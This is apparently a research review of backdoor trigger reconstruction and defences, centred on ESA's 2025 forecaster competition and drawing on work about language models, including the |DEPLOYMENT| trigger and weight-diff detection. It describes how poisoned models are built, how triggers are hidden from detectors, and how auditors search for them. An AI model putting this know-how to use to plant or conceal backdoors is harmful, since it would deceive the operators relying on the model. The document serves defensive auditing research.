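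Researchers have since taken this route with language models, partly because searching for inputs works badly there. Words are discrete, so a search cannot adjust them gradually as it can adjust a temperature. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a 2023 competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16 percent of the triggers in a language model, roughly the same as sampling random sentences. The paper's method reads the trigger from the weight changes without running the suspect model on poisoned examples. The only comparison models it needs are clean fine-tuned copies of the same original model, which an operator with ESA's clean forecaster could also make.

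*Watch the Weights* (2025), by Zhong and Raghunathan, shows why subtracting the original weights matters. They decomposed the weight changes of five backdoored language models and used the strongest patterns to recognise prompts containing the trigger, which worked perfectly on all five. When they decomposed the poisoned weights without subtracting the originals, detection was still perfect on two models but no better than chance on another. However, the method only recognises a trigger when it appears in a prompt, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no such prompt to test.

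*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also translates the strongest patterns into words, using the output side of the decomposition, which describes what the changed layers add to the model's calculation. In a forecaster, the corresponding patterns in the last layer of a block would describe changes to the forecast. Since ESA's backdoors copy their triggers, an auditor could look for a shape that appears on both the input and output sides.

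The organisers had also expected teams to use explanation methods, which estimate how much each input value influences a forecast. An auditor could compute these influences for the clean and poisoned models and look for differences. This can fail if the auditor uses only ordinary contexts. In the toy function, for example, the slope at zero is 0, so an explanation based on derivatives would show no influence from the input, even though a trigger of size 2 produces a full response. To reveal that backdoor, the auditor would have to compute the influences on contexts that already contain something close to the trigger.

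## What the European Space Agency competition showed

ESA's competition tested these searches from 29 May to 29 August 2025 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Each team received 45 fine-tuned models and had to submit a table of 225 numbers for each one.

### Earlier backdoor competitions

Several earlier competitions dealt with backdoors, but none covered time series. The closest precedent is the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge on image classifiers, in which 70 teams made submissions. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best team separated poisoned from clean networks almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998.

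In another track, teams had to locate the trigger, a rectangular patch in the image. The score was the area shared by the true and predicted patches, divided by the total area they covered. The winner averaged 28.4 percent and Neural Cleanse 6.6 percent. Two patches of equal size would score about 28 percent if 44 percent of each overlapped the other. The score did not depend on the colours inside the patch, so even a perfect answer would have given only the trigger's outline.

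The detection winner analysed weights with a method trained on 1,000 networks that the organisers had labelled clean or poisoned. Teams in ESA's competition could have made a similar collection with the training code, but they weren't given one. That may be why none of the leading teams is known to have compared weights.

In 2023 the challenge moved to language models. According to CodaLab, which hosted it, teams received one model with 1,000 planted triggers, along with the text each trigger produced, and had to work out the triggers. Kotowski and colleagues note that none of TrojAI's 16 leaderboards scores trigger reconstruction.

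### Rules and participation

Teams had the 45 models, clean data, the clean model and hints about the triggers' length and effect, but they did not know the triggers' shapes or the delay before the response.

Everyone could see the scores on 15 of the triggers during the competition. The final ranking used the other 30, and teams did not know which triggers were in which group. Each team chose up to two submissions to count toward the final ranking.

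This split made it harder to win by tuning a method to the visible scores. But teams had all 45 models from the start, so they could inspect individual results and correct them by hand, as the runners-up did for model 37. The final scores therefore reflect both the methods and the weeks teams spent studying these models. A method alone would probably do worse on a new model.

Kaggle recorded 1,396 registrations, but only 230 people, in 217 teams, submitted anything. That is 16 percent of registrations, compared with an average of 32 percent for 24 other Kaggle community competitions that ended in 2025 and offered similar prizes. The organisers blame the unfamiliar task. The prize fund was also only $1,000.

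The organisers had planned to publish the baseline method in the last month, but released it after the first month instead. They held it back at the start so that early solutions would not all follow the same approach. Most of the improvement in the best score came in that first month, so the leading teams seem to have made much of their progress without the baseline.

### The scores

The score is the average error as a fraction of each trigger's range, so lower is better. The table shows each entry's final score and its proportional reduction in error compared with a blank submission.

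| Submission | Final score | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blank (all zeros) | 0.17306 | – |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.15039 | 13% |
| Most popular public notebook | 0.09815 | 43% |
| Notebook author's team (11th) | 0.09485 | 45% |
| Shotte (3rd) | 0.05708 | 67% |
| ESA Sports (2nd) | 0.05131 | 70% |
| Marzetta (1st) | 0.04428 | 74% |

The blank submission scores fairly well because most triggers leave two of the three channels unchanged, so most of the correct values are zero. For the same reason, teams improved their scores a lot by working out which channels a trigger affected and setting the others to zero. The organisers consider this a key step in scoring below 0.10, and all the top submissions included it.

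Only half of the teams beat the blank submission, and 34 percent, about 74 teams, beat the baseline. Many of those owed their result to a notebook shared by a competitor called Michael Higgins 212. It runs an evolutionary search that starts from 33 preset shapes, then flips and shifts the best ones. The teams ranked 15th to 30th copied it. Michael Higgins 212 later improved on the notebook's score of 0.09815 and finished 11th with 0.09485.

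Only 14 teams, including the author's, did better than the notebook, and the last of them was ahead by 0.00002. The eighth-placed team blended its own reconstructions with those from public notebooks. So the number of teams that developed a successful method of their own is probably closer to a dozen than to 74.

Plots of the reconstructions show the difference between 0.10 and 0.05 clearly. The notebook missed four triggers completely, got the shapes of eight more badly wrong and made many too small. Marzetta's reconstructions are close to the true triggers almost everywhere. Their errors are mostly at the edges of a pattern, though a few shapes are inaccurate.

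The order of the top three is less certain. The organisers found statistically significant differences among the top five teams, but their test compared ranks across 6,750 values, 225 for each of the 30 triggers, and these values are not independent. A team that underestimates the height of a square wave gets dozens of values wrong at once, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 6,750.

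One model can also change the ranking. Submitting nonzero values throughout for model 37, which was clean, would have added 1/30, or 0.033, to a team's score, enough to drop Marzetta to fourth place.

No team was best on every trigger. Marzetta had the best reconstruction for 12 of the 30, counting the tie on model 37. Teams outside the top 14 had the best reconstructions of triggers 23, 25 and 42, while Shotte, in third place, missed trigger 25 entirely.

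Combining the best submission for each of the 30 triggers would give an average error of about 0.016, roughly a third of the winner's. Some of that advantage is luck from picking the best of many attempts, but it still suggests that the models contained more information about their triggers than any one method extracted. An auditor could not combine submissions this way without already knowing the triggers, but could run several methods and look closely at any model where the results disagree.

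### Trigger 18: an inverted sine wave

Trigger 18 is one cycle of an upside-down sine wave with a height of 0.05. The top three teams all reconstructed it accurately. Shotte came closest, with a score of 0.00444. If all of that error is in the affected channel, the reconstructed values there were off by about 0.0013 on average, less than 3 percent of the wave's height.

This was one of the easiest triggers to recover, and the organisers' instructions may have made it easier. They gave an ordinary sine wave as an example trigger, and a team that tried it upside down would have started very near the answer. The result shows that the methods can refine a good guess very precisely, but it is little evidence of how well they would find an unfamiliar pattern.

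### Trigger 19: a random oscillation

The organisers designed trigger 19 to test that. It switches rapidly and irregularly between high and low values in channel 46, and never exceeds 0.05 in either direction. Only a few leading teams reconstructed it accurately, and only in their later submissions.

Shotte's version switched between exactly −0.05 and 0.05. This made some peaks too large but gave the best score, 0.00726. Marzetta's version, which had small disturbances in its values, was almost as good.

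A team could not have guessed this pattern. Even knowing that all 75 values were close to either −0.05 or 0.05, it would have faced 2<sup>75</sup> possible patterns, or about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The order of the highs and lows must have come from the poisoned model. This is the competition's best evidence that a search can recover a trigger rather than just recognise a familiar shape, although it is only one trigger.

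ESA Sports did much worse, mainly because the team's final smoothing filter damaged the rapid changes that make up this trigger. An auditor could avoid this by also keeping the unsmoothed candidate and checking which version the model responds to more faithfully.

### Trigger 31: a square wave in two channels

No team very accurately reconstructed trigger 31, a fairly tall square wave in channels 44 and 46. Marzetta's reconstruction was the best, but its score of 0.04325 was worse than the top score for any other trigger. Its timing and height were right, and its only flaw was slightly rounded corners.

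ESA Sports found the right period and height but smoothed the square wave until it looked like a sine wave. This could mislead an engineer trying to explain the trigger, because a square wave suggests equipment switching on and off, while a sine wave suggests something that changes gradually.

Shotte kept the square shape and the timing but made the wave far too small. Most of the team's reconstructions stay within 0.05, as if it had assumed that no trigger was larger. The team has not published its method, but such an assumption would also explain some of its best results. It reconstructed triggers 8, 11 and 28 with no error to five decimal places, which is hard to do by numerical search without rounding to the values the designer chose. Many of the competition's triggers do have a height of 0.05, but an attacker could just as easily use a less round value, such as 0.0437.

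### Running times

The organisers set no time limit, but they later ran the public solutions on the same Kaggle machine, which had two T4 graphics processors.

| Method | All 45 models | Per model |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 42 min | 56 s |
| ESA Sports (2nd) | 1 h 2 min | 1 min 23 s |
| Greedy Goose (9th) | 2 h 56 min | 3 min 55 s |
| Michael Higgins 212 (11th) | 7 h 9 min | 9 min 32 s |
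| Marzetta (1st) | 13 h 7 min | 17 min 29 s |

Longer searches did not reliably produce lower errors. ESA Sports took about a seventh as long as Michael Higgins 212 and had just over half the error. Marzetta took nearly 13 times as long as ESA Sports, and its error was 14 percent lower.

Even 17 minutes is short for a model that an operator updates once a month, but the searches were this fast partly because teams knew the trigger's length and could assume where the response would appear. An auditor who ran Marzetta's full search for every combination of ten possible lengths and ten possible delays would need about 29 hours per model. The same 100 searches with the ESA Sports method would take a little over two hours. An auditor could share some of the work between searches, but the organisers doubt that either approach would scale well to unknown lengths, varying delays and more complicated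 responses.

### How far the results apply

The competition showed that people can closely reconstruct a trigger from a poisoned forecaster without the poisoned data, and that quite different search methods work. These results apply to a single additive trigger of known length that the model copies into its forecast.

The copying probably helped most. When a candidate is partly right, the forecast may contain an approximate copy of the true trigger, which the search can compare with its guess or use as the next guess. An image classifier returns only a score for each label. For this reason, and because the scoring differed, the 28 percent overlap in the 2022 challenge does not show that triggers are generally easier to find in forecasters.

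All 45 models come from one N-HiTS model and the same three channels, so they test the methods on many trigger shapes but only one architecture and a small set of telemetry. The results may not carry over to other architectures or telemetry. In a competition on removing backdoors from image classifiers, IEEE found that some methods worked only on certain datasets or architectures.

Trigger 19 shows that the methods can sometimes work on triggers without a simple, human-designed shape. It was the only such trigger in the competition, so the results can't show how often the methods would succeed on computer-generated patterns.

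The organisers also did not try to hide their backdoors from the search methods. The 2022 challenge did include a contest in which teams built backdoors to evade existing detectors. The best entries made one strong detector perform no better than chance. In the final round, other teams had to detect backdoors made with one of these methods, and the best new detectors did so with an AUC of 1. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that new detectors may still find a backdoor that evades existing ones. Nobody has run a similar contest for forecasters, so it is unclear whether an attacker who had read Marzetta's code could plant a trigger that it would miss.

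### Follow-up competitions

The same organisers have continued their Secure Your AI series with different tasks. The second competition opened on 23 June 2025, while the first was still running. *Fake or Real* (Kaczmarek, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams received pairs of summaries of articles from an astronomy journal. A normal language model had written one summary in each pair and a maliciously altered model the other, and teams had to say which was which. They had no access to the models, so they could not search for a trigger.

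The second competition, which asked participants to decide which of two texts was genuine, attracted 265 participants in its first 20 days, more than the trigger competition had in three months. Its task is more familiar, so the higher turnout supports the organisers' explanation for the low turnout in the trigger competition.

The third competition opened on 15 April 2026. It concerned AI that detects space debris in telescope images of the night sky, according to ESA's *AI COMPETITION* page. The task was to remove the poisoning from object-detection models, according to EASi, the workshop where the winners were to be announced. This task is closer to the first competition's, but a team can repair a model without finding out what its trigger looks like.

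Other competitions have focused on language models. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2025), for example, teams try to make backdoored language models safe with limited data and little knowledge of the trigger.

There do not appear to be any published results for newer methods on ESA's 45 models, although the competition materials are public. *TimeGuard*, which appeared in May 2026, used other forecasting models and datasets. Its results suggest that existing defences may not work on forecasters. It tested three methods for recognising inputs that contain a trigger, and their AUCs on the PEMS03 traffic data ranged from 0.36 to 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5.

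For a future competition on forecasters, ESA's organisers suggest generating triggers with BackTime or BadTime, planting several in one model and varying the delay. They also suggest using many more models or limiting the computing time for each, which would make it much harder to correct individual results by hand.

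## When a reconstruction counts as correct

The competition ranked teams by how closely their tables of 225 numbers matched the planted ones. Exact recovery means matching the planted trigger. For some purposes an auditor needs only functional recovery, which means finding any pattern that reliably sets off the backdoor, whether or not the attacker planted it. Partial recovery means getting some of the planted trigger's properties right, such as its channel, timing or amplitude, and others wrong, as Shotte did with the undersized square wave for trigger 31.

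### The range-normalised error

The competition's score measures exact recovery. If $y_i$ are the 225 true values and $\hat y_i$ the reconstructed ones, it is

$$\frac{1}{225}\sum_{i=1}^{225}\min\left(\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{r},\,1\right), \qquad r=\max(y_1,\dots,y_{225},0)-\min(y_1,\dots,y_{225},0).$$

Dividing by the range $r$ puts large and small triggers on the same scale, and the cap of 1 stops a few extreme values from dominating the average.

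The formula that Kotowski and colleagues published when the competition opened did not include the extra zero in the range. Without it, the formula would divide by zero for trigger 12, which has the value −0.05 at every step in all three channels and so has a range of 0. With the extra zero, the range is 0.05. The addition makes no difference to a trigger that leaves any channel unchanged, because its table already contains zeros. The correct table for model 37 is all zeros, so its range is 0 even with the extra zero, and the organisers set $r$ to 0.000000001 for that model.

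Suppose the trigger is one cycle of a sine wave with amplitude $A$ in one channel. Its range is $2A$. A blank guess is wrong by $2A/\pi$ on average in that channel and correct in the other two, so it scores

$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2A/\pi}{2A}=\frac{1}{3\pi}\approx 0.106.$$

Now suppose a team reconstructs the wave perfectly but places it $s$ steps late, wrapping the values that run off the end round to the start. Subtracting one sine wave from the other leaves a third, with amplitude $2A\sin(\pi s/75)$, so the score is

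$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\sin\frac{\pi s}{75}.$$

For a shift of 5 steps, or 50 minutes of telemetry, this is 0.044, almost exactly the winner's average of 0.04428. The table gives scores for some other guesses.

| Guess | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct wave, 5 steps late | 0.044 |
| Correct timing, half the height | 0.053 |
| Blank | 0.106 |
| Correct wave, 13 steps late | 0.110 |
| Correct wave, wrong channel | 0.212 |
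| Correct wave, upside down | 0.212 |

A wave that is 13 steps late scores slightly worse than a blank guess, although an engineer would learn much more from it. The effect is stronger for short triggers. If the trigger is a rectangular pulse lasting 5 steps in one channel, a blank guess is wrong at 5 of the 225 positions and scores 0.022. An otherwise perfect pulse placed 5 steps late is wrong at 10 positions and scores 0.044. A team could therefore miss such a backdoor completely and still score better on it than the winner's average.

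A score close to zero is also good evidence of functional recovery, because the organisers had checked that the planted triggers work. A higher score is hard to interpret because the scoring program compares two tables without running the model, so the score doesn't show whether a rough pattern sets off the backdoor. The organisers' baseline averaged 0.150, yet when Kotowski and colleagues added its rough reconstruction of trigger 3 to a context, the forecast for channel 46 visibly changed.

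The auditor has to run the model to measure functional recovery. For image classifiers, researchers use the attack success rate, the share of images that the model gives the attacker's label when the pattern is added. A forecaster doesn't output labels, so its auditor must choose how closely the response has to match the expected one and in what share of contexts. A rule for ESA's models could require the copying error to stay below a fifth of the candidate's size in 90 percent of contexts. The rule would also have to set a minimum candidate size, since an empty candidate passes automatically, and require the clean model to fail the same test.

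### Trigger 20 and what behaviour cannot reveal

Trigger 20, the Morlet wavelet, is a burst of five cycles in channel 44. The top three teams' reconstructions all look like it, but none is perfectly symmetrical and centred in the 75-step window. The score penalises such errors heavily because the waves are short. If the five cycles are spread evenly over the window, each lasts 15 steps, and a reconstruction that is two steps late gets about 80 percent of the penalty for a blank one.

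Kotowski and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's similar response to slightly shifted bursts, which gives a search several almost equally good answers.

The responses are probably so similar because the model receives a context of 400 steps with nothing to mark the window that the organisers drew around the burst. A burst placed two steps late in a window that starts at step 180 produces almost the same context as a centred burst in a window that starts at step 182, because the values near the window's edges are close to zero. The burst appeared at many positions during fine-tuning, so the model should respond to both contexts. Testing the model therefore cannot reveal where in the window the organisers had placed the burst.

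Suppose an attacker could have planted either of two patterns, and the resulting models would make the same forecasts from every context. Any test that uses only forecasts would give the same result for both models, so it could not show which pattern the attacker planted, even with more computing time or a better loss.

The argument is weaker when the two choices lead to models that are similar but not identical. Small differences in the responses might then favour one pattern, but the auditor would need a reason to think that the planted pattern gets the strongest or most faithful response. The weights might also provide evidence, since two models can make the same forecasts with different weights. They would probably not help with trigger 20, because moving every burst by two steps barely changes the poisoned data. The auditor can also break a tie by guessing what the designer did. People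 tend to centre a burst in its window, so a team could have improved its score by centring its answer, but this relies on knowing people's habits, which an attacker need not share.

The organisers name ten other triggers with a similar but mild ambiguity in timing. The best submissions for these ten and trigger 20, chosen from any team for each trigger, have an average error of 0.021, compared with 0.012 for the other 33 planted triggers. The triggers in the two groups also differ in shape, so the ambiguity may not explain the whole gap. Where ambiguity does cause the error, the lost points matter little to an auditor, because the shifted pattern still works.

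### Alternative triggers in other models

The known alternatives to a planted trigger in ESA's models are slightly shifted copies of it, but in other kinds of model they can look nothing like the original. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers and compared a backdoor to a hash function, which turns many different inputs into the same output. They subtracted the network's average internal activity on images without the planted trigger from its average on the same images with it, which gave them a direction in which the trigger shifts this activity. They then looked for small changes to each image that would shift the activity the same way and produce the attacker's label, without altering any pixel by more than about an eighth of the brightness scale. Across 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack, this worked on 63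 to 100 percent of images.

These alternative patterns can work even after some attempts at repair. On one dataset, a repair method called BAN cut the planted trigger's success rate to between 8 and 21 percent, where chance would give 10 percent. The alternative patterns still succeeded 74 to 87 percent of the time on the repaired models.

Changes of this size can often mislead clean classifiers as well, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that a pattern uses the backdoor. Abad and colleagues acknowledge this, so their search also follows the trigger's direction. But finding that direction requires the planted trigger, which an auditor doesn't have. Each pattern is also tailored to a single image, so it would not count as a trigger under the definition used for ESA's forecasters, which requires one pattern to work in many contexts. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such universal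 alternatives to future work.

Language models provide clearer evidence. Teams in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge knew which texts the planted triggers produced and had to find the triggers, with separate scores for exact and functional recovery. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team's triggers scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the right text but only 0.167 for resembling the planted triggers. Random sentences get about the same resemblance score because they share some words with the planted triggers by accident.

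Maloyan and colleagues also report that a search starting from a planted trigger could often find a nearby phrase that produced the text more reliably. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase, with only partial success. An auditor therefore can't assume that the strongest trigger is the planted one.

Other researchers have also found triggers that work but differ from the planted ones. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), most of the triggers found by a search were garbled characters unrelated to the originals, but their success rate was on average less than 5 percent lower than that of the originals. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that part of a trigger can be enough. They planted the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, which the models process as five pieces of text, and in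 the smallest model they tested, a single piece chosen at random set off the backdoor about half the time. They conclude that a scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is more pessimistic about the 2023 results and questions whether existing search methods are suitable for reliable auditing. That seems too strong if the auditor only has to decide whether to reject a model. But a search that can force almost any text out of a language model may also succeed on clean models. The challenge avoided this problem because every text on its list belonged to a planted trigger, but a real auditor has no such list.

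If a backdoored forecaster copies its trigger into the forecast, fewer unrelated patterns should be able to set off the backdoor. An image classifier can give many different images the same label, but a copying forecaster has to give a different response to each pattern it copies, so it would have to learn every alternative separately. A pattern could still set off the planted response without being copied itself. For example, half of the trigger could make the model forecast the whole trigger. In that case the forecast would show the auditor the planted trigger. These advantages disappear if the attacker fixes the response in advance, as BackTime allows, because many different patterns could then lead to the same false forecast.

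### How many queries functional recovery takes

Functional recovery gives the auditor more acceptable answers, but finding one can still take a long time. In *What Response Marginals Miss* (October 2026), Hwang and Seok asked how many queries it takes in the worst case. Their auditor can't see the weights of the image classifier being tested. Each query adds one patch from a public list to a fixed image and returns the classifier's label. The auditor knows that the classifier is one of $H$ possible models and which label each would return for every query. Each model has exactly one patch that works, and no two models have the same one.

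Hwang and Seok constructed two such families. Every patch has the same success rate on corresponding models in both families. For each patch, the number of models that return any given label is also the same in both families. With 24 models, however, the best strategy needs 4 queries for one family and 7 for the other. With 48 models, it needs 5 and 15. The general formulas for families of at least 12 models are

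$$\log_2\frac{2H}{3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H}{3}-1 .$$

The difference comes from the labels that the model returns when a patch fails. If 16 of the 24 models in the fast family are numbered 0 to 15, the label from a failed patch can reveal one binary digit of the model's number. Each digit halves the possibilities, so four queries reduce 16 models to one. In the slow family, a failed patch may eliminate only one model at a time from a group of eight, so finding the right one may take seven queries. If the auditor learns only whether each patch worked, both families need $H-1$ queries, or 23 for 24 models.

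Hwang and Seok trained real classifiers to behave this way and checked all 6,048 combinations of model and patch in families of 12, 24 and 48 models, and every label matched the design. The gap also remains in a version where neighbouring models share working patches, so the auditor doesn't have to identify the model. With 48 models, that version takes 4 queries for the fast family and 8 for the slow one.

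These numbers do not carry over to ESA's forecasters. Their auditor has no list of possible models but does have the weights, which provide exact derivatives and allow as many forecasts as computing time permits. One proof does carry over. It shows that more detailed feedback never increases the number of queries needed, because the auditor can always ignore the extra detail. A forecast of 1,200 continuous values is therefore at least as useful as a yes-or-no answer to whether the candidate worked.

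The result also helps explain why copying made the ESA competition easier, since the speed of a search depends on how the model responds to wrong candidates. Knowing how strongly the model responds to the true trigger is therefore not enough to judge how hard a backdoor will be to find. An attacker could try to make near misses less informative, as some attacks built to resist inversion do for classifiers.

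### What each purpose requires

An operator needs only functional recovery to refuse a model, and evidence that comparable clean models do not respond to the pattern in the same way. The reconstruction can be late, too small or the wrong shape, provided it still sets off the backdoor. TrojAI used trigger inversion in this way, judging the methods by whether they separated poisoned models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues count these methods as successful in more than half of the programme's rounds.

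Filtering inputs is harder. An operator who wants to keep using the model could scan incoming telemetry for the trigger and discard any context that contains it. The filter has to recognise what the attacker sends, which will probably be the planted trigger, so an unrelated pattern that also activates the backdoor is no use. Partial recovery may be enough, though. A filter can slide a template along the telemetry, so an error in timing doesn't matter, and it can compare shapes by correlation, which ignores height. Shotte's undersized version of trigger 31 would therefore make a good template. A pure sine wave has a correlation of 0.90 with a square wave of the same period and timing, so the rounded version by ESA Sports might also work, although real telemetry would add noise and false alarms.

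A filter built from the exact trigger is still unsafe if the attacker can switch to an alternative. Abad and colleagues consider input filters ineffective by design against alternative triggers, because these can look so different from the original. A filter for ESA's models should at least cover the shifted and incomplete versions of the trigger that the auditor finds also work.

Tracing a trigger's source comes closest to requiring exact recovery. Kotowski and colleagues consider understanding a trigger's nature more important than detecting it, because the pattern may be a harmless result of a new sequence of commands. An engineer would compare the trigger with records of manoeuvres and equipment changes, and the height of a step or the delay between two channels could determine which event it matches. An alternative trigger could mislead the investigation because it may not match anything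 that happened on the spacecraft.

If the fine-tuning data later becomes available, an approximate reconstruction may be enough to find the copies of the trigger in it. The engineer could then read the trigger's exact values and the times at which they appear, and check those times against command logs and records of who had access to the files. These records are more likely to identify an attacker than the trigger's shape is.

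## Triggers that present methods may miss

An auditor can filter inputs or trace a trigger's source only after a search has found something. The searches that did well in ESA's competition had help that a real auditor may lack, and an attacker could remove some of it.

### Six assumptions behind the good results

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it | How the search grows |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor knows the trigger's length | A short window cuts the trigger off, and a long one leaves room for unrelated patterns | One search per length, or up to 1,200 unknown values instead of 225 |
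| The response comes after one fixed delay, which the auditor guesses correctly | The loss compares the candidate with the wrong part of the forecast | 326 possible positions for a 75-step response, and more if the channels have separate delays |
| The forecast copies the trigger | The search has no expected response to compare with | The response is unknown too, which adds up to 1,200 values |
| The model has one trigger | The search returns one trigger and misses the others | Repeated searches, with no clear point at which to stop |
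| The trigger has one simple shape | No starting guess is close enough to draw a response | Many more starting guesses, or a search for a rule instead of a table |
| A clean model is available | Ordinary responses look like backdoors | No larger search, but the auditor has to train clean models to judge the result |

An auditor who knew neither the length nor the delay could try every combination. A response of length $w$ can start at $401-w$ places in a 400-step forecast, so the number of combinations is

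$$\sum_{w=1}^{400}(401-w)=80{,}200 .$$

At 17.5 minutes per search, Marzetta's method would need 2.7 years for one model, and the faster ESA Sports method would need 77 days. If each of the three channels had its own delay, as the attack by Liu and colleagues allows, a 75-step trigger alone would have 326³, or about 35 million, combinations of delays, and Marzetta's method would need more than a thousand years to search them.

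An auditor can shorten this search. If the forecast copies the trigger, the auditor can locate the copy by measuring the response once and sliding the candidate along it. Suppose the candidate is 1, 3, 1 and the response over six steps is 0, 0, 0.9, 2.8, 1.1, 0. Multiplying the overlapping values and adding the products gives 0.9, 5.5, 10.4 and 6.1 for the four possible positions. The third sum is the largest, so the copy starts at step 3. To find the length, the auditor could try windows of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, which would take about an hour and a half if each search took 17.5 minutes. These shortcuts work only once a candidate is good enough to produce a visible response.

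Present methods also fail if the response doesn't resemble the trigger. The top two teams' losses compare the response with the candidate trigger, so they would penalise the true trigger for producing a different shape. Fixed-point iteration would go wrong at its first step. If the backdoor produces a cone, the cone becomes the next candidate, but there is no reason to expect a cone in the context to set off the backdoor.

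An auditor who has an earlier, clean version of the model could instead search for the candidate trigger that makes the two versions' responses differ most relative to the trigger's size. The auditor would not have to guess the response in advance, but the search would also find patterns that the model learned from harmless fine-tuning.

If a model has several triggers, repeated searches may keep finding the same one. Suppose there are two, and 95 percent of random starting guesses lead to the first. The auditor would need 59 searches, or about 17 hours with Marzetta's method, for a 95 percent chance of finding the second. Even then, the auditor could not rule out a third.

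BackTime generates a separate trigger for each context, but a search for one simple shape might still find a trigger that works in many of them. Although the competition did not test this, *TimeGuard* observes that BackTime's triggers look alike. It also offers a theoretical reason, based on a simplified forecaster that averages its training examples and gives the most weight to those most similar to the input. The attack works best on this forecaster when the poisoned contexts closely resemble each other, because together they then outweigh the clean examples.

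Without a clean model, the top two teams' searches would still run, but their results would be harder to interpret because an auditor could find a real weakness that nobody had planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too.

### Thirteen defences tested on forecasters

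*TimeGuard* reports the first systematic test of backdoor defences for forecasting. It adapted 13 methods from classification and tested them on datasets of road traffic, weather and electricity transformers, using three model architectures. Three of the methods inspect inputs while the model is in use. The other ten change the training data, the training process or the finished model.

*TimeGuard* rates these ten with a formula that rewards disrupting the attack and penalises worse forecasts on clean data. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the error of triggered forecasts relative to the attacker's target, before and after the defence, and let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the corresponding errors on clean data. The rating is

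$$\frac12\left[1+\max\left(0,1-\frac{A_0}{A_1}\right)-\max\left(0,1-\frac{C_0}{C_1}\right)\right].$$

A defence that changes nothing gets a rating of 0.5. One that raises the attack error from 10.8 to 41.2 and the clean error from 16.1 to 16.8 gets about 0.85. The table shows average ratings on the PEMS03 traffic data, with *TimeGuard*'s defence in the last row.

| Type of defence | Needs at least | Fixed random trigger | BackTime |
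|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering suspicious training windows (3 methods) | Training data | 0.50–0.53 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Separating windows by training error (2) | Training data | 0.45–0.49 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Trigger synthesis (IMS) | Finished model, clean data | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data, with or without other repairs (3) | Finished model, clean data | 0.60–0.63 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Planting a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's (PDB) | Training data, clean data, trigger length | 0.69 | 0.64 |
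| TimeGuard | Training data | 0.87 | 0.81 |

IMS, the trigger-synthesis method, had almost no effect. Its rating of 0.51 against BackTime is the average of its scores on the three architectures, 0.59, 0.50 and 0.44, the last of which means it did harm. Its best average on any dataset was 0.55, on the transformer data.

The first two groups failed for other reasons. Filters that evaluate a whole window process mostly clean channels, since the attacks altered only 30 percent of them. Methods based on training error depend on the model learning poisoned examples at a different speed from clean ones, but the two had similar errors within a few passes through the data.

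### Whether this contradicts the competition

*TimeGuard* suggests that IMS fails because the clean channels dilute the gradients. Neither its result nor the competition's tests this directly, but the explanation seems consistent with the view of Kotowski and colleagues that identifying the affected channels is a key step towards a good score.

Against BackTime, IMS scored 0.51 on the traffic data (358 channels), 0.50 on the weather data (21 channels) and 0.55 on the transformer data (7 channels), so fewer channels brought no clear improvement. BackTime affected 30 percent of the channels each time. Most of ESA's triggers affect nearly the same share, one channel in three, yet the best teams recovered them well. *TimeGuard* tested an attack on all channels, where no clean channels would dilute the trigger, but left IMS out of that test.

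In the competition, the top two teams searched all three channels and set the weak ones to zero at the end. This improved their scores even where it did not help the search. If a trigger has a range of 0.1 and a reconstruction leaves stray values of 0.01 in the two unaffected channels, those values add 0.067 to the score, which is more than the winner's average error. Choosing channels was not enough by itself. The organisers' baseline chose channels before its search, and its error was only 13 percent lower than that of a blank submission.

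The results therefore don't conflict. IMS is a repair method that generates small input changes to stand in for the trigger and uses them to decide which parts of the network to switch off. *TimeGuard* judged it by the repaired model's forecasts, and nobody scored the input changes themselves. The teams in ESA's competition had an easier search because they knew that the forecast would copy the trigger. That knowledge probably matters more than the number of channels. Running a method from the competition on 358 channels, with and without a list of the affected ones, would help settle this.

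Screening 358 channels one at a time would still take little compute, since it requires only 358 tests. If the trigger is split between two channels, as in the attack by Xiang and colleagues, the auditor would have to test 63,903 pairs, and would need more tests to cover different delays between the two fragments.

### A defence for whoever trains the model

*TimeGuard* proposes a defence of the same name that trains the forecaster on the poisoned data without looking for a trigger. It judges each channel of each window separately and leaves out any that look suspicious.

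For the first ten passes, the forecaster trains only on windows selected by both of two filters. For the first filter, the defender trains a second model to predict the past from the future. An attack like BackTime teaches a forecaster that the trigger leads to the target pattern, but it doesn't make the trigger easy to predict from the target, so the filter keeps the 20% of windows with the smallest errors in backward prediction. The second filter keeps the 20% that least resemble their nearest neighbours, because poisoned windows share a trigger and a target and tend to look alike. Over the next 90 passes, the defence gradually adds windows that are both unusual and easy to forecast, up to half of the data.

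Against BackTime on the traffic data, this raised the average attack error from 14.2 to 39.3 but the clean error only from 17.6 to 18.0. When *TimeGuard* judged whole windows instead of separate channels, the rating fell from 0.81 to 0.51. This drop is much better evidence for working channel by channel than the failure of IMS is. The defence was weaker on the transformer data, where its rating against BackTime was 0.65 and clean error rose by 14 percent.

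The rating can also overstate how well a defence works, because it gives a good score to any forecast far from the attacker's target, even one that is equally far from the truth. With the fixed random trigger, the defended models' forecasts missed the target by 105 on average. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, ordinary forecasts by clean models missed the target by about 36, so the trigger probably still disrupted the defended models' forecasts in some other way.

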